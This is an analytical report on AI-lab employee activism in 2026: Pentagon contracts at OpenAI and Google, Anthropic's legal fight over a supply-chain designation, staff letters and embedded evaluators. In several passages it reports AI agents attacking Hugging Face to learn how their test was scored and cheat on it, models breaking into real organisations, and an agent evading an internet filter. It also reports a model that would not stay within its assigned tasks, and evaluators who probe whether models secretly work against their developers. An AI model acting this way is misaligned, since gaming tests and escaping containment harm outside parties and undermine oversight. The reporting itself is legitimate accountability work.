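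The amendment is a stronger written commitment than a blog post because OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 3 March that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the new language but had not yet signed it.

Public pressure probably caused the amendment. OpenAI acted within days, added protection on the point that critics had raised, and admitted that it had handled the announcement badly. The users' influence is much harder to separate from that of the staff, the press and the lawyers who found gaps in the wording, because all of them were complaining during the same weekend.

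Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March because she thought the company had not deliberated enough over domestic surveillance and lethal autonomy. OpenAI had already settled the new wording, so her resignation did not cause the change.

### Staff who went to court for a competitor

On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the designation in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Some employees of its competitors Google and OpenAI supported it by filing an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court. Turner, who signed the brief, says they argued as technical experts that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate. They filed in Washington on 13 March "in their personal capacities", according to the docket summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Microsoft filed a brief as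 a company, but Google did not.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was the most prominent signatory. His signing showed that the concern reached the top of Google's research staff, though Google itself did not comment.

We can't tell whether the brief affected the judges. Anthropic won in California but lost in Washington, where 149 former judges, several retired military officers, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations also supported the company. The brief may have had more effect on the Pentagon. In a March report that Turner reproduces, *The New York Times* cited a former official who said that the employees' participation had added to doubts about Google among some officials, who remembered Project Maven and worried that Google might back out again.

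Those doubts may have helped the contract's opponents by delaying the deal, as Turner believes. But they also gave Google a reason to reassure a nervous customer by asking for fewer restrictions.

### How Google came to sign

Turner's plan to stop Google's contract depended on a few people who would be very hard to replace. He guessed that Google would ignore the loss of 100 ordinary research engineers but might listen to ten stars, or even to Dean alone. Dean co-led work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, and had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

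Turner first posted about the Pentagon's demands in a staff discussion channel, where one message received more than 125 heart reactions. He believed Google disapproved of organising in large channels, so he noted who had reacted and approached them privately. About 250 people signed a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. Several senior employees also indicated they would confront Pichai if Dean did so first.

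As far as outsiders can tell, Dean never triggered it. Turner met him on 17 March but declined to describe most of the conversation. Turner infers from the weakness of the final contract that Dean did not threaten to leave. That is plausible but uncertain, since Dean could have made the threat and Pichai could have refused to yield. Dean left Google in August, at the same time as a reorganisation of Google DeepMind's leadership (Fortune, 2026). Turner welcomed the departure but noted that no public information linked it to the Pentagon.

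Turner had also written a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body. The body would have advised Google's leaders on contracts and could have delayed each one by up to ten days. All of Google's AI staff would have learned from a yearly report if the leaders had overruled it. Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, told Turner on 1 April to have two senior policy staff assess the proposal. Members of their team seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months.

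Turner had less success outside the company. At a conference in Paris on 25 February, he asked the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit, to support Anthropic publicly. By his account, the audience backed a statement almost unanimously in a show of hands, and an official promised to poll members. He says neither the poll nor the statement appeared. The show of hands let everyone in the room see how many others agreed, but only the organisation's leaders could issue a statement in its name.

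In late April, more than 560 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. The letter's signatories argued that harmful uses could occur without employees' knowledge. Their number passed 600, but on 27 April the press reported that Google had signed a Pentagon contract. Turner says managers had spent March assuring him that Google would not accept such terms.

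Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose". IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that it also has wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight, including in the choice of targets. Turner points out that the contract says the Pentagon "should not" use the models in these ways, which he considers unenforceable. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who later resigned, said Google seemed to have no right to veto a use and little ability to see how the Pentagon deployed its models. If they are right, Google's limits express a position more than they bind anyone. Google maintains that its agreements set conditions on both uses.

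Staff may have had more influence over work that was openly about weapons. Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract at around the same time, and takes this as a sign that its ethics review can sometimes block a project. A contract that covers every lawful purpose is harder to review, because nobody knows in advance what the customer will do.

### The resignations and the union drive

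Turner left in June and published his account in July. Kirsch resigned in early October, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, worked her last day on 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare*.

Liguori had used AI to make electrical grids more efficient, work with no obvious military purpose. She left over Google's cloud contract with Israel as well as its Pentagon contract. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS) describes how a colleague who was leaving on ethical grounds introduced her to a union drive at DeepMind in London. Liguori had been thinking of quitting but stayed another year to organise, and she helped arrange a demonstration outside the office in February 2026. The day after news of the Pentagon contract broke, she began what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave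 and holiday to stop working.

She later decided that petitions were not enough and said, "We should have gone on strike this year." A strike would have shown how many people were willing to lose pay over the contract, which the February and April letters did not. It is unclear whether enough colleagues would have joined. The union drive helped some opponents keep working together after each letter, but it did not stop the contract.

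The three employees left separately after Google had signed, so managers could treat the departures as individual losses. If the three had announced together in March that they would resign unless Google obtained binding limits, Google would have had a demand it could meet, though three people might still have been too few. Google responded to the October resignations by saying it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*.

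### Why did OpenAI change its terms when Google did not?

Loss of customers, media attention and the timing of the contracts could each explain the difference.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Visible rush to delete ChatGPT | No comparable campaign against Gemini |
| Media attention | Intense, and focused on the wording of one contract | Spread over two months, with the final terms emerging after Google signed |
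| Stage of the contract | Agreed, but with new language still unsigned | Under negotiation during the staff campaign, then signed |
| What critics wanted | Mainly clearer limits on surveillance | At first two red lines, then no classified work at all |
| Chief executive's public position | Had endorsed both red lines the day before the deal | No similar pledge from Pichai |
| Result | Extra written limits within three days | Limits that critics consider non-binding |

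The risk of losing customers fits the outcome well. OpenAI depends heavily on ChatGPT, which a dissatisfied user can delete in seconds. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and many people use its AI features through products they would find hard to give up. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much money it stood to lose, and we would expect the same result if its executives had worried only about embarrassment.

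Media attention may also have contributed. Altman had told staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, then signed a contract hours after the government punished Anthropic for keeping them. Journalists could compare the two events and look for loopholes in the contract extracts that OpenAI had published. The extracts also gave critics specific wording to correct, whereas Google's staff had to oppose terms they hadn't seen.

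The evidence on timing is mixed. OpenAI could add clauses easily because the Pentagon had just broken with one supplier and would not have wanted to lose another. Google's employees had about two months before their company signed but still got little, so an open negotiation was not enough by itself. By April the Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI, so it could have turned down conditions from Google more easily.

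The size of the demands may matter as much as any of these factors. OpenAI could add a few sentences on surveillance and keep its contract, but Google would have had to give up its contract to meet the April letter's demand. Luders's scheme would predict more resistance at Google even if both companies faced the same pressure.

Two cases aren't enough to choose between these explanations because the companies differed in all of these ways at once. Any one of these differences, or several together, could have produced the result. xAI had accepted the lawful-use standard before the February letter, without a comparable public revolt by staff or users. That fits the idea that pressure matters, but xAI's owner may have had no objection to the terms. It would be more useful to compare two companies that faced similar demands at the same stage of a negotiation, only one of which was losing customers.

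The results are also more similar than the table may suggest. Both companies accepted all lawful uses as the starting point, and neither gave outsiders a way to check what the Pentagon did. OpenAI's critics won better wording on surveillance, which could matter a lot if a dispute arises, but they did not get Anthropic's terms.

### Where Anthropic and the Pentagon stood in late 2026

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to overturn each designation separately. It won an early ruling against the first in California on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second. On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, struck down the first designation. She found that it was also unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements on AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's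 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 25 September the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", so the majority thought Anthropic could be a risk without meaning any harm. Their evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from one agency's researchers. Anthropic had also objected that an operation the department might carry out would break Claude's terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law in the Washington case also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

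Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Until a court or the Pentagon changes the second designation, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

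The separation took longer in practice than the announcement suggested. The Pentagon reportedly kept using Claude in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, and in September it was still preparing to move its classified work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 20 November Emil Michael, the official in charge of the negotiations, said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", and he still called Anthropic a supply chain risk.

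Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure that no court has assessed. It still had access to investors, and its initial public offering on the Nasdaq on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company might not have survived the same penalty.

The Washington ruling may make it harder for employees elsewhere to win firm red lines. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. On that reasoning, a chief executive who criticises mass surveillance in a speech is safer than one who insists on banning it in a contract. Seventeen former national security officials warned the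 court in October that companies could not keep their safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. The Pentagon does not reject every restriction, since OpenAI kept some limits without being punished. But most of those limits refer back to the law, and staff who want their employer to go further are now asking it to risk being excluded as Anthropic was.

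## Did employees' calls to slow down change the companies' conduct in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in the summer and autumn of 2026, but security failures explain those pauses better than pressure from staff does. Employees' calls to slow down probably had more influence on the companies' promise of embedded evaluators. By December, Anthropic had begun to keep that promise and OpenAI had kept only part of it.

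### What the July letter asked for

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Outside investigators later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to cheat on it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

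*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after the disclosure, with more than 1,100 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated AI development, AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors. The letter did not name specific tools, but a technical tool might let inspectors confirm that a data centre was not secretly conducting a large training run, and a governance tool might be a body that decides when everyone should slow down.

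The signatories did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted, although the headline on Gold's CNN report described them as calling for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and "they don't want a pause".

Anthropic, like OpenAI, endorsed the request. It told CNN it was "glad to see broad agreement" on the need for such tools, including the ability to slow AI down. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when Gold reported the story.

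### Why people disagreed about the letter's worth

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that such strong consensus in an industry with many bitter rivalries was a warning that people should take seriously. On this view the letter was a first step in a negotiation, because a laboratory considering a slowdown wants to know whether its rivals would join, and senior people at most of them had now signed. Mowshowitz, who would have asked for more, thought the letter at least showed that many employees expected automated research to speed up soon and were terrified of the consequences.

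The case against the letter is that it bound nobody's employer. An executive could sign it, wait for Washington to act and lobby over what that action should be. Wiblin gives a possible example in his December essay on holding AI companies to account. He describes a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the letter, had quietly circulated. Under the draft, as Wiblin reads it, the government could halt a training run only through these steps:

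- The Commerce Secretary personally approves a detailed case and takes it to a single federal court in Washington.
- The government shows that the risk is imminent, explains how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and proves that no milder measure would work.
- The judge decides the case afresh, without deferring to the regulator.
- The order expires after 45 days, and the government has to prove the whole case again to renew it.

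The draft would also stop American states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or obtain independent evaluations. Wiblin campaigns for tougher treatment of the companies, and he acknowledges that the White House would keep other powers, such as export controls. A company could also consistently want both an international system for slowing AI and strict limits on a regulator that might misuse an emergency order. But if Wiblin's description of the draft is fair, Anthropic was asking for an emergency power that would be very hard to use. The draft is better evidence than a signature of what the company would accept in law.

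The government was already holding companies back before the petition appeared. In the preceding two months, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. Although these restrictions affected releases and access, and didn't necessarily slow the internal research that worried the signatories, they changed what the companies did within weeks.

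### Coxon's resignation and the days that followed

Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made him more worried that companies could not control what they were building. "It was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped," he said in an interview reprinted in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026).

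Coxon told his colleagues little about AI that they didn't already know. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, and another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". He had brought a private worry closer to common knowledge, and others soon spoke under their own names. On the same day, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who later resigned over its Pentagon contract, wrote on the Friday that he feared AI would kill everyone.

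Some employees now asked for much more than *Pacing the Frontier* had. *The New York Times* (reprinted in *The Irish Times*) interviewed a dozen people at the leading companies, and six said workers were urging executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. That week Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories. On 12 September Amodei promised embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman soon matched the promise.

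The timing is weak evidence that Coxon prompted the new policy, because four days is a short time in which to decide on it and write a 3,800-word essay about it. Anthropic had also been giving METR internal data since mid-August for a separate study of its research speed, according to ETV Bharat, so it already had some experience with an outside assessor. Coxon's resignation could still have brought the essay forward or persuaded Amodei to go further in it. Amodei and Altman both offered outside scrutiny and a slowdown that depended on others, rather than the pause that some of their staff were asking for.

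The resignation had a clearer effect on public debate. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations and regulation, and Representative Ro Khanna described the employees' statements as a wake-up call. Lawmakers too can ignore a researcher's forecast, but they can also subpoena executives, which gives an executive more reason to worry about a warning from his own staff once Congress has heard it.

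### Pauses, a shelved model and a voluntary accord

OpenAI first paused some training because of the Hugging Face attack. Axios reported at the end of July that Altman said the breach had forced the pause. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it had also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

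In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it then stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In late September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks.

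| When | What the company did | Reason or purpose it gave | What probably explains it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI paused some training | The Hugging Face attack and the need for stronger controls | A security failure |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and some training | Better alignment and security | Security failures during its own tests |
| September and October | Anthropic promised embedded evaluators, then gave METR access | Public accountability for information it can't publish | Incidents, reputation and politics, with staff pressure a plausible contributor |
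| Late September | OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models | More safeguards needed | Repeated security failures |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | The model's behaviour and the cost of another incident |
| 29 September | Six companies signed the White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Political pressure and the prospect of binding rules |
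| November | OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors | A clearer public view of its safety work, and the accord | Political and legal pressure, and Anthropic's example |

Employee pressure is a poor explanation for the summer pauses, because the July letter did not ask for a pause and the more forceful appeals reported after Coxon resigned came later. The late September pause is harder to judge, since it came about two weeks after employees had urged executives to stop. Their appeals may have made it harder to treat another breach as minor. But OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which suggests it paused to fix a specific problem. A response to the employees' main fear would also have addressed how fast research should go once the safeguards were in place.

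OpenAI's written commitments may also have contributed to the pause. Under its Preparedness Framework, it had pledged to pause development of a model that reached the "critical" level of risk until it had better controls. According to Nolan, several outside experts thought the July incident might have reached that threshold, though OpenAI had not confirmed this at the time. If the pledge influenced the pause, employees had less need to demand one.

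Shelving Astra went against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest, since a new model brings in customers, and this makes the safety explanation more credible. OpenAI could still have acted out of self-interest, because another attack by its agents could have brought lawsuits and damaged its plans to sell shares. There is no public evidence that employees had asked for Astra to be withheld, though they may well have done so privately.

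The employees who wanted a slower pace had so far won more ways to observe AI development, but none of these steps shows that the industry slowed down. METR's data on Anthropic's acceleration ran to late October, six weeks after Amodei's essay, and METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow the company within the next 12 months. ETV Bharat reported that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

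### What the evaluators could see by December

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, which left much to be negotiated.

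Both companies initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic then became more open during the talks. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which included private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. The next day Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. METR had some leverage of its own, because Amodei's essay had singled it out as a suitable evaluator and a public refusal would have embarrassed Anthropic.

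Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic normally withholds information about model architecture because evaluators may also work with rivals, but it says it will generally try to share it, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

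Other evaluators get less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of the three tiers CNA describes. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier, where an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The term "embedded evaluators" can therefore cover quite different arrangements, even within one company.

OpenAI's four agreements were narrower than METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

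| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, incidents and practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months, with staff whom OpenAI has approved for interviews |
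| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | The study of misbehaviour covers only that run at first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks, with approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

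OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents this as a pilot. The company told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships and that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). It also pointed out that embedded evaluation has no standards, which is a fair reason to start with a pilot. But Altman had promised "employee-like access", and Anthropic had arranged something close to it in about a month.

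The rules on talking to staff matter most for employees with a safety concern. If someone outside the approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who is afraid of her manager therefore can't use Apollo as a confidential channel. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work.

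Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish. Suppose an approved engineer says that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms Mowshowitz reproduces. OpenAI also cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms guard against publishing rumours, but they let OpenAI block an important allegation when employees' statements are the only evidence.

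Before it accepted these terms, Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that meaningful outside testing required access equivalent to an employee's. It reasoned that a model can cause harm inside a company long before release, as the Hugging Face attack had shown, so a final check of the finished model comes too late. Apollo may have decided that this limited access was better than none, or that it could win more later. But if every assessor accepts less access than it considers necessary, a company has less reason to offer more.

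Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made the harsher criticism that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate. It also described the investigation after the Hugging Face attack, when three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents, whose analysis was often wrong or overconfident. The new assessments last longer, but a short visit followed by a large volume of records could cause the same problem.

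By the end of November, METR had been working inside Anthropic for about six weeks. OpenAI had signed agreements and described the scope of the work, but still referred to METR's assessments as future work. Neither company's embedded evaluators seem to have published an assessment yet. So far, OpenAI had turned Altman's promise into a more detailed but weaker written commitment.

Employees did not visibly enforce either promise. Former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions there unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz, and outside researchers complained to the press. Current staff do not appear to have published a letter pressing Altman to do what he said. Some may have thought the pilot was a reasonable start, and others may have objected internally or kept quiet after OpenAI's October dismissals. This was a missed opportunity, because the demand was simple and the chief executive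 had already endorsed it.

Other pressures on OpenAI were easier to see. California sued the company around the time of the announcement, citing 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". OpenAI wrote only that the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* overstated this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act. No law required the assessments, and Mowshowitz thought nobody was forcing OpenAI to act, but refusing them would have been awkward for a company that had signed the accord and was facing a lawsuit and a federal investigation.

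### The coalition, the films and the October walkout

Coxon's resignation also helped employees who wanted a more lasting organisation. Two days later, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. According to The Irish Times, it had begun as an informal project to win "stronger safeguards" and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin addressed people who were thinking of leaving and asked those who stayed to consider how to use their leverage.

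A coalition like this could check whether a promise is being kept long after the press has lost interest, which Google's employees found difficult after Project Maven. It could compare the access evaluators receive with what the chief executives pledged, and tell staff at both companies what is missing. The coalition has no publicly known results so far, but it is too new for that to mean much.

The nonprofit Palisade Research published filmed interviews on the website frominside.ai with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, out of 22 it had recorded. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, and said he stayed only because he believed his work reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious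 of her because a laboratory paid her.

The films show why each person is worried, and a current employee who appears on camera takes a personal risk. But the films are poor evidence of what most staff think. According to SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledged that it had approached people through its own contacts and that safety teams were overrepresented. The interviews also did not give the companies a single demand to accept or refuse.

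Members of the public held the National Walkout to Freeze AI on 20 October. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner groups, including unions, environmental campaigns and the Women's March. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development* reports protests in more than 50 American cities. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covers the one outside OpenAI's headquarters.

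The walkout withdrew little or no labour from AI companies. In Colorado, students made speeches about cheating, jobs and the environment, and an organiser demanded a statewide moratorium from legislators, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. The organisers' website quoted a warning much like Hubinger's about AI killing all humans, so employees' public statements had given the campaign useful material. There is no sign that the protests changed any laboratory's plans. They are more likely to affect what politicians think voters will support.

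### Why one company's staff can win only so much

The companies' main argument against slowing down alone is that a rival would take the lead. Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that everyone slowed down. The invented numbers below show how much each of two laboratories values each outcome.

| | Laboratory B slows | Laboratory B races |
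|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Laboratory A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Without pressure, laboratories A and B both race, and each gets a payoff of 2. Suppose A's staff reduce their employer's payoff from racing by 1.5, through resignations and slower hiring. Racing then gives A 2.5 if B slows down and 0.5 if B races, so A slows down in either case. B keeps racing and gets 4. A's staff have won everything they asked for, but the most advanced models still improve at B's pace. If B's staff apply the same pressure, both laboratories slow down and get 3 each.

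Employees therefore have a good reason to organise across companies. *Pacing the Frontier* brought together the right people for this, but its signatories did not threaten to make racing harder. A cross-company pledge to stop particular work would come closer to such a threat, if enough of the people whose work mattered most were willing to keep it.

Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how far the problem is purely one of coordination, and that they could stop unilaterally, SMARTmania reported. His objection amounts to changing the numbers in the table. If a laboratory believes that racing could destroy it along with everyone else, racing may be worth only 2 when its rival slows and 0.5 when its rival races, so slowing down is better in both cases. An executive could reply that a rival might cause the same disaster anyway, which would also reduce the value of slowing alone. The disagreement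 is mainly about how much danger one company adds by continuing, and a company that stands to earn billions from continuing has a financial interest in judging that danger to be small.

The companies could try to resolve the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together. Two people with knowledge of the matter told *The New York Times* that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they did. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a joint delay of new models might look like such an agreement even if the reason was safety. A government-backed arrangement would reduce that risk. That makes the petition's appeal to Washington easier to understand, but it also lets executives agree with their staff and tell them to wait for the government.

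Foreign competition makes it easier for companies to defend waiting to slow down. Chinese companies were producing competitive models and might have continued at full speed even if every American laboratory slowed down. OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning to sell shares to the public, and investors would ask why a company had let competitors overtake it.

Staff at a single company have a better chance of winning measures that don't delay its models, such as evaluators or incident reports. Altman could quickly match Amodei's promise on evaluators because it did not require OpenAI to fall behind its competitors. Competition also limits openness. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in METR's November report by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, ETV Bharat reported.

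## How do companies respond, and what protects people who speak?

If a company punishes employees for speaking out, fewer will do so next time. American labour law gives these employees patchy protection because it covers action over working conditions, while many of AI safety researchers' concerns are about danger to the public.

### From concession to dismissal

Companies have responded to organised objections in at least seven ways.

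| Response | Example | Effect on the next protest |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | OpenAI dropped its restrictive exit terms in 2024 | Staff learn that pressure can work and may ask for more |
| Partial concession | OpenAI gave outside assessors less access than Altman had promised | Some supporters are satisfied and stop pushing |
| Endorsing a mild request | OpenAI welcomed *Pacing the Frontier* | Objectors have to explain what more they want |
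| Delay | Google DeepMind staff said a review of Turner's proposed contract limits would take months, and Google signed within four weeks | The decision is made before objectors get an answer |
| Restricting internal discussion | Google closed many mailing lists after the Maven protests | Objectors struggle to find each other |
| Contractual silence | OpenAI made departing staff promise not to criticise it | Outsiders can't tell who is content and who is gagged |
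| Dismissal | Google in 2024 and OpenAI in 2026 | Speaking becomes more dangerous |

Punishing employees who speak makes each remaining signal more informative but reduces how much the company learns overall. Suppose 50 of an AI company's 1,000 employees have seen evidence that a model is dangerous. When speaking is safe, 40 of them sign a letter, along with 160 colleagues who are worried but have seen no evidence. One signature in five comes from someone with evidence. After a few dismissals, only ten people with evidence and five without it are willing to sign. Two-thirds of the signatures now come from people with evidence, but 40 of the 50 employees who have seen it stay silent, up from ten.

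Even this assumes that people with evidence are the most willing to take risks, when some of them may have the most to lose.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed, so colleagues could not know whether a former employee was staying silent about safety because of money.

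Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The news site Vox then revealed the terms. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, which OpenAI had never carried out. Within about a week, the company told former employees they would keep their shares and released most of them from the promise.

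The exposure almost certainly caused the change, because OpenAI gave up the exact terms the press had criticised, and did so within days. The concession was also easy to make, because the company said it had never used its power over vested shares, and keeping that power would have put off recruits. Former employees could check the result, since each received notice of the release. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he could not have known he would when he refused to sign.

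In June he and 12 others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", the letter from current and former laboratory staff. They argued that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, as Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
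- support open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against people who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI's new exit terms partly met the first request. The last request is much harder for a company to accept, because an employee and a manager will often disagree about whether the other channels have failed. The signatories could not rely on existing law because, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

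### The Google sit-ins

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at the company's New York and Sunnyvale offices to protest Project Nimbus, a cloud and AI contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Google dismissed about 28 people that week and more soon afterwards.

Google said that everyone it dismissed had been "directly and definitively involved in disruption inside our buildings" and that colleagues had felt threatened. Some of the dismissed workers replied that many of them had never entered the protest areas. At the end of April they filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, accusing Google of retaliating against protected activity. According to HR NEWS, no outcome has been publicly reported.

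The outcome of the dispute may depend partly on the form of the protest. The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that workers who seize and hold their employer's property lose their protection, though workers in shorter, more peaceful stoppages can keep it. An employee who occupied an executive's office would therefore have a weaker case than one who handed out leaflets nearby.

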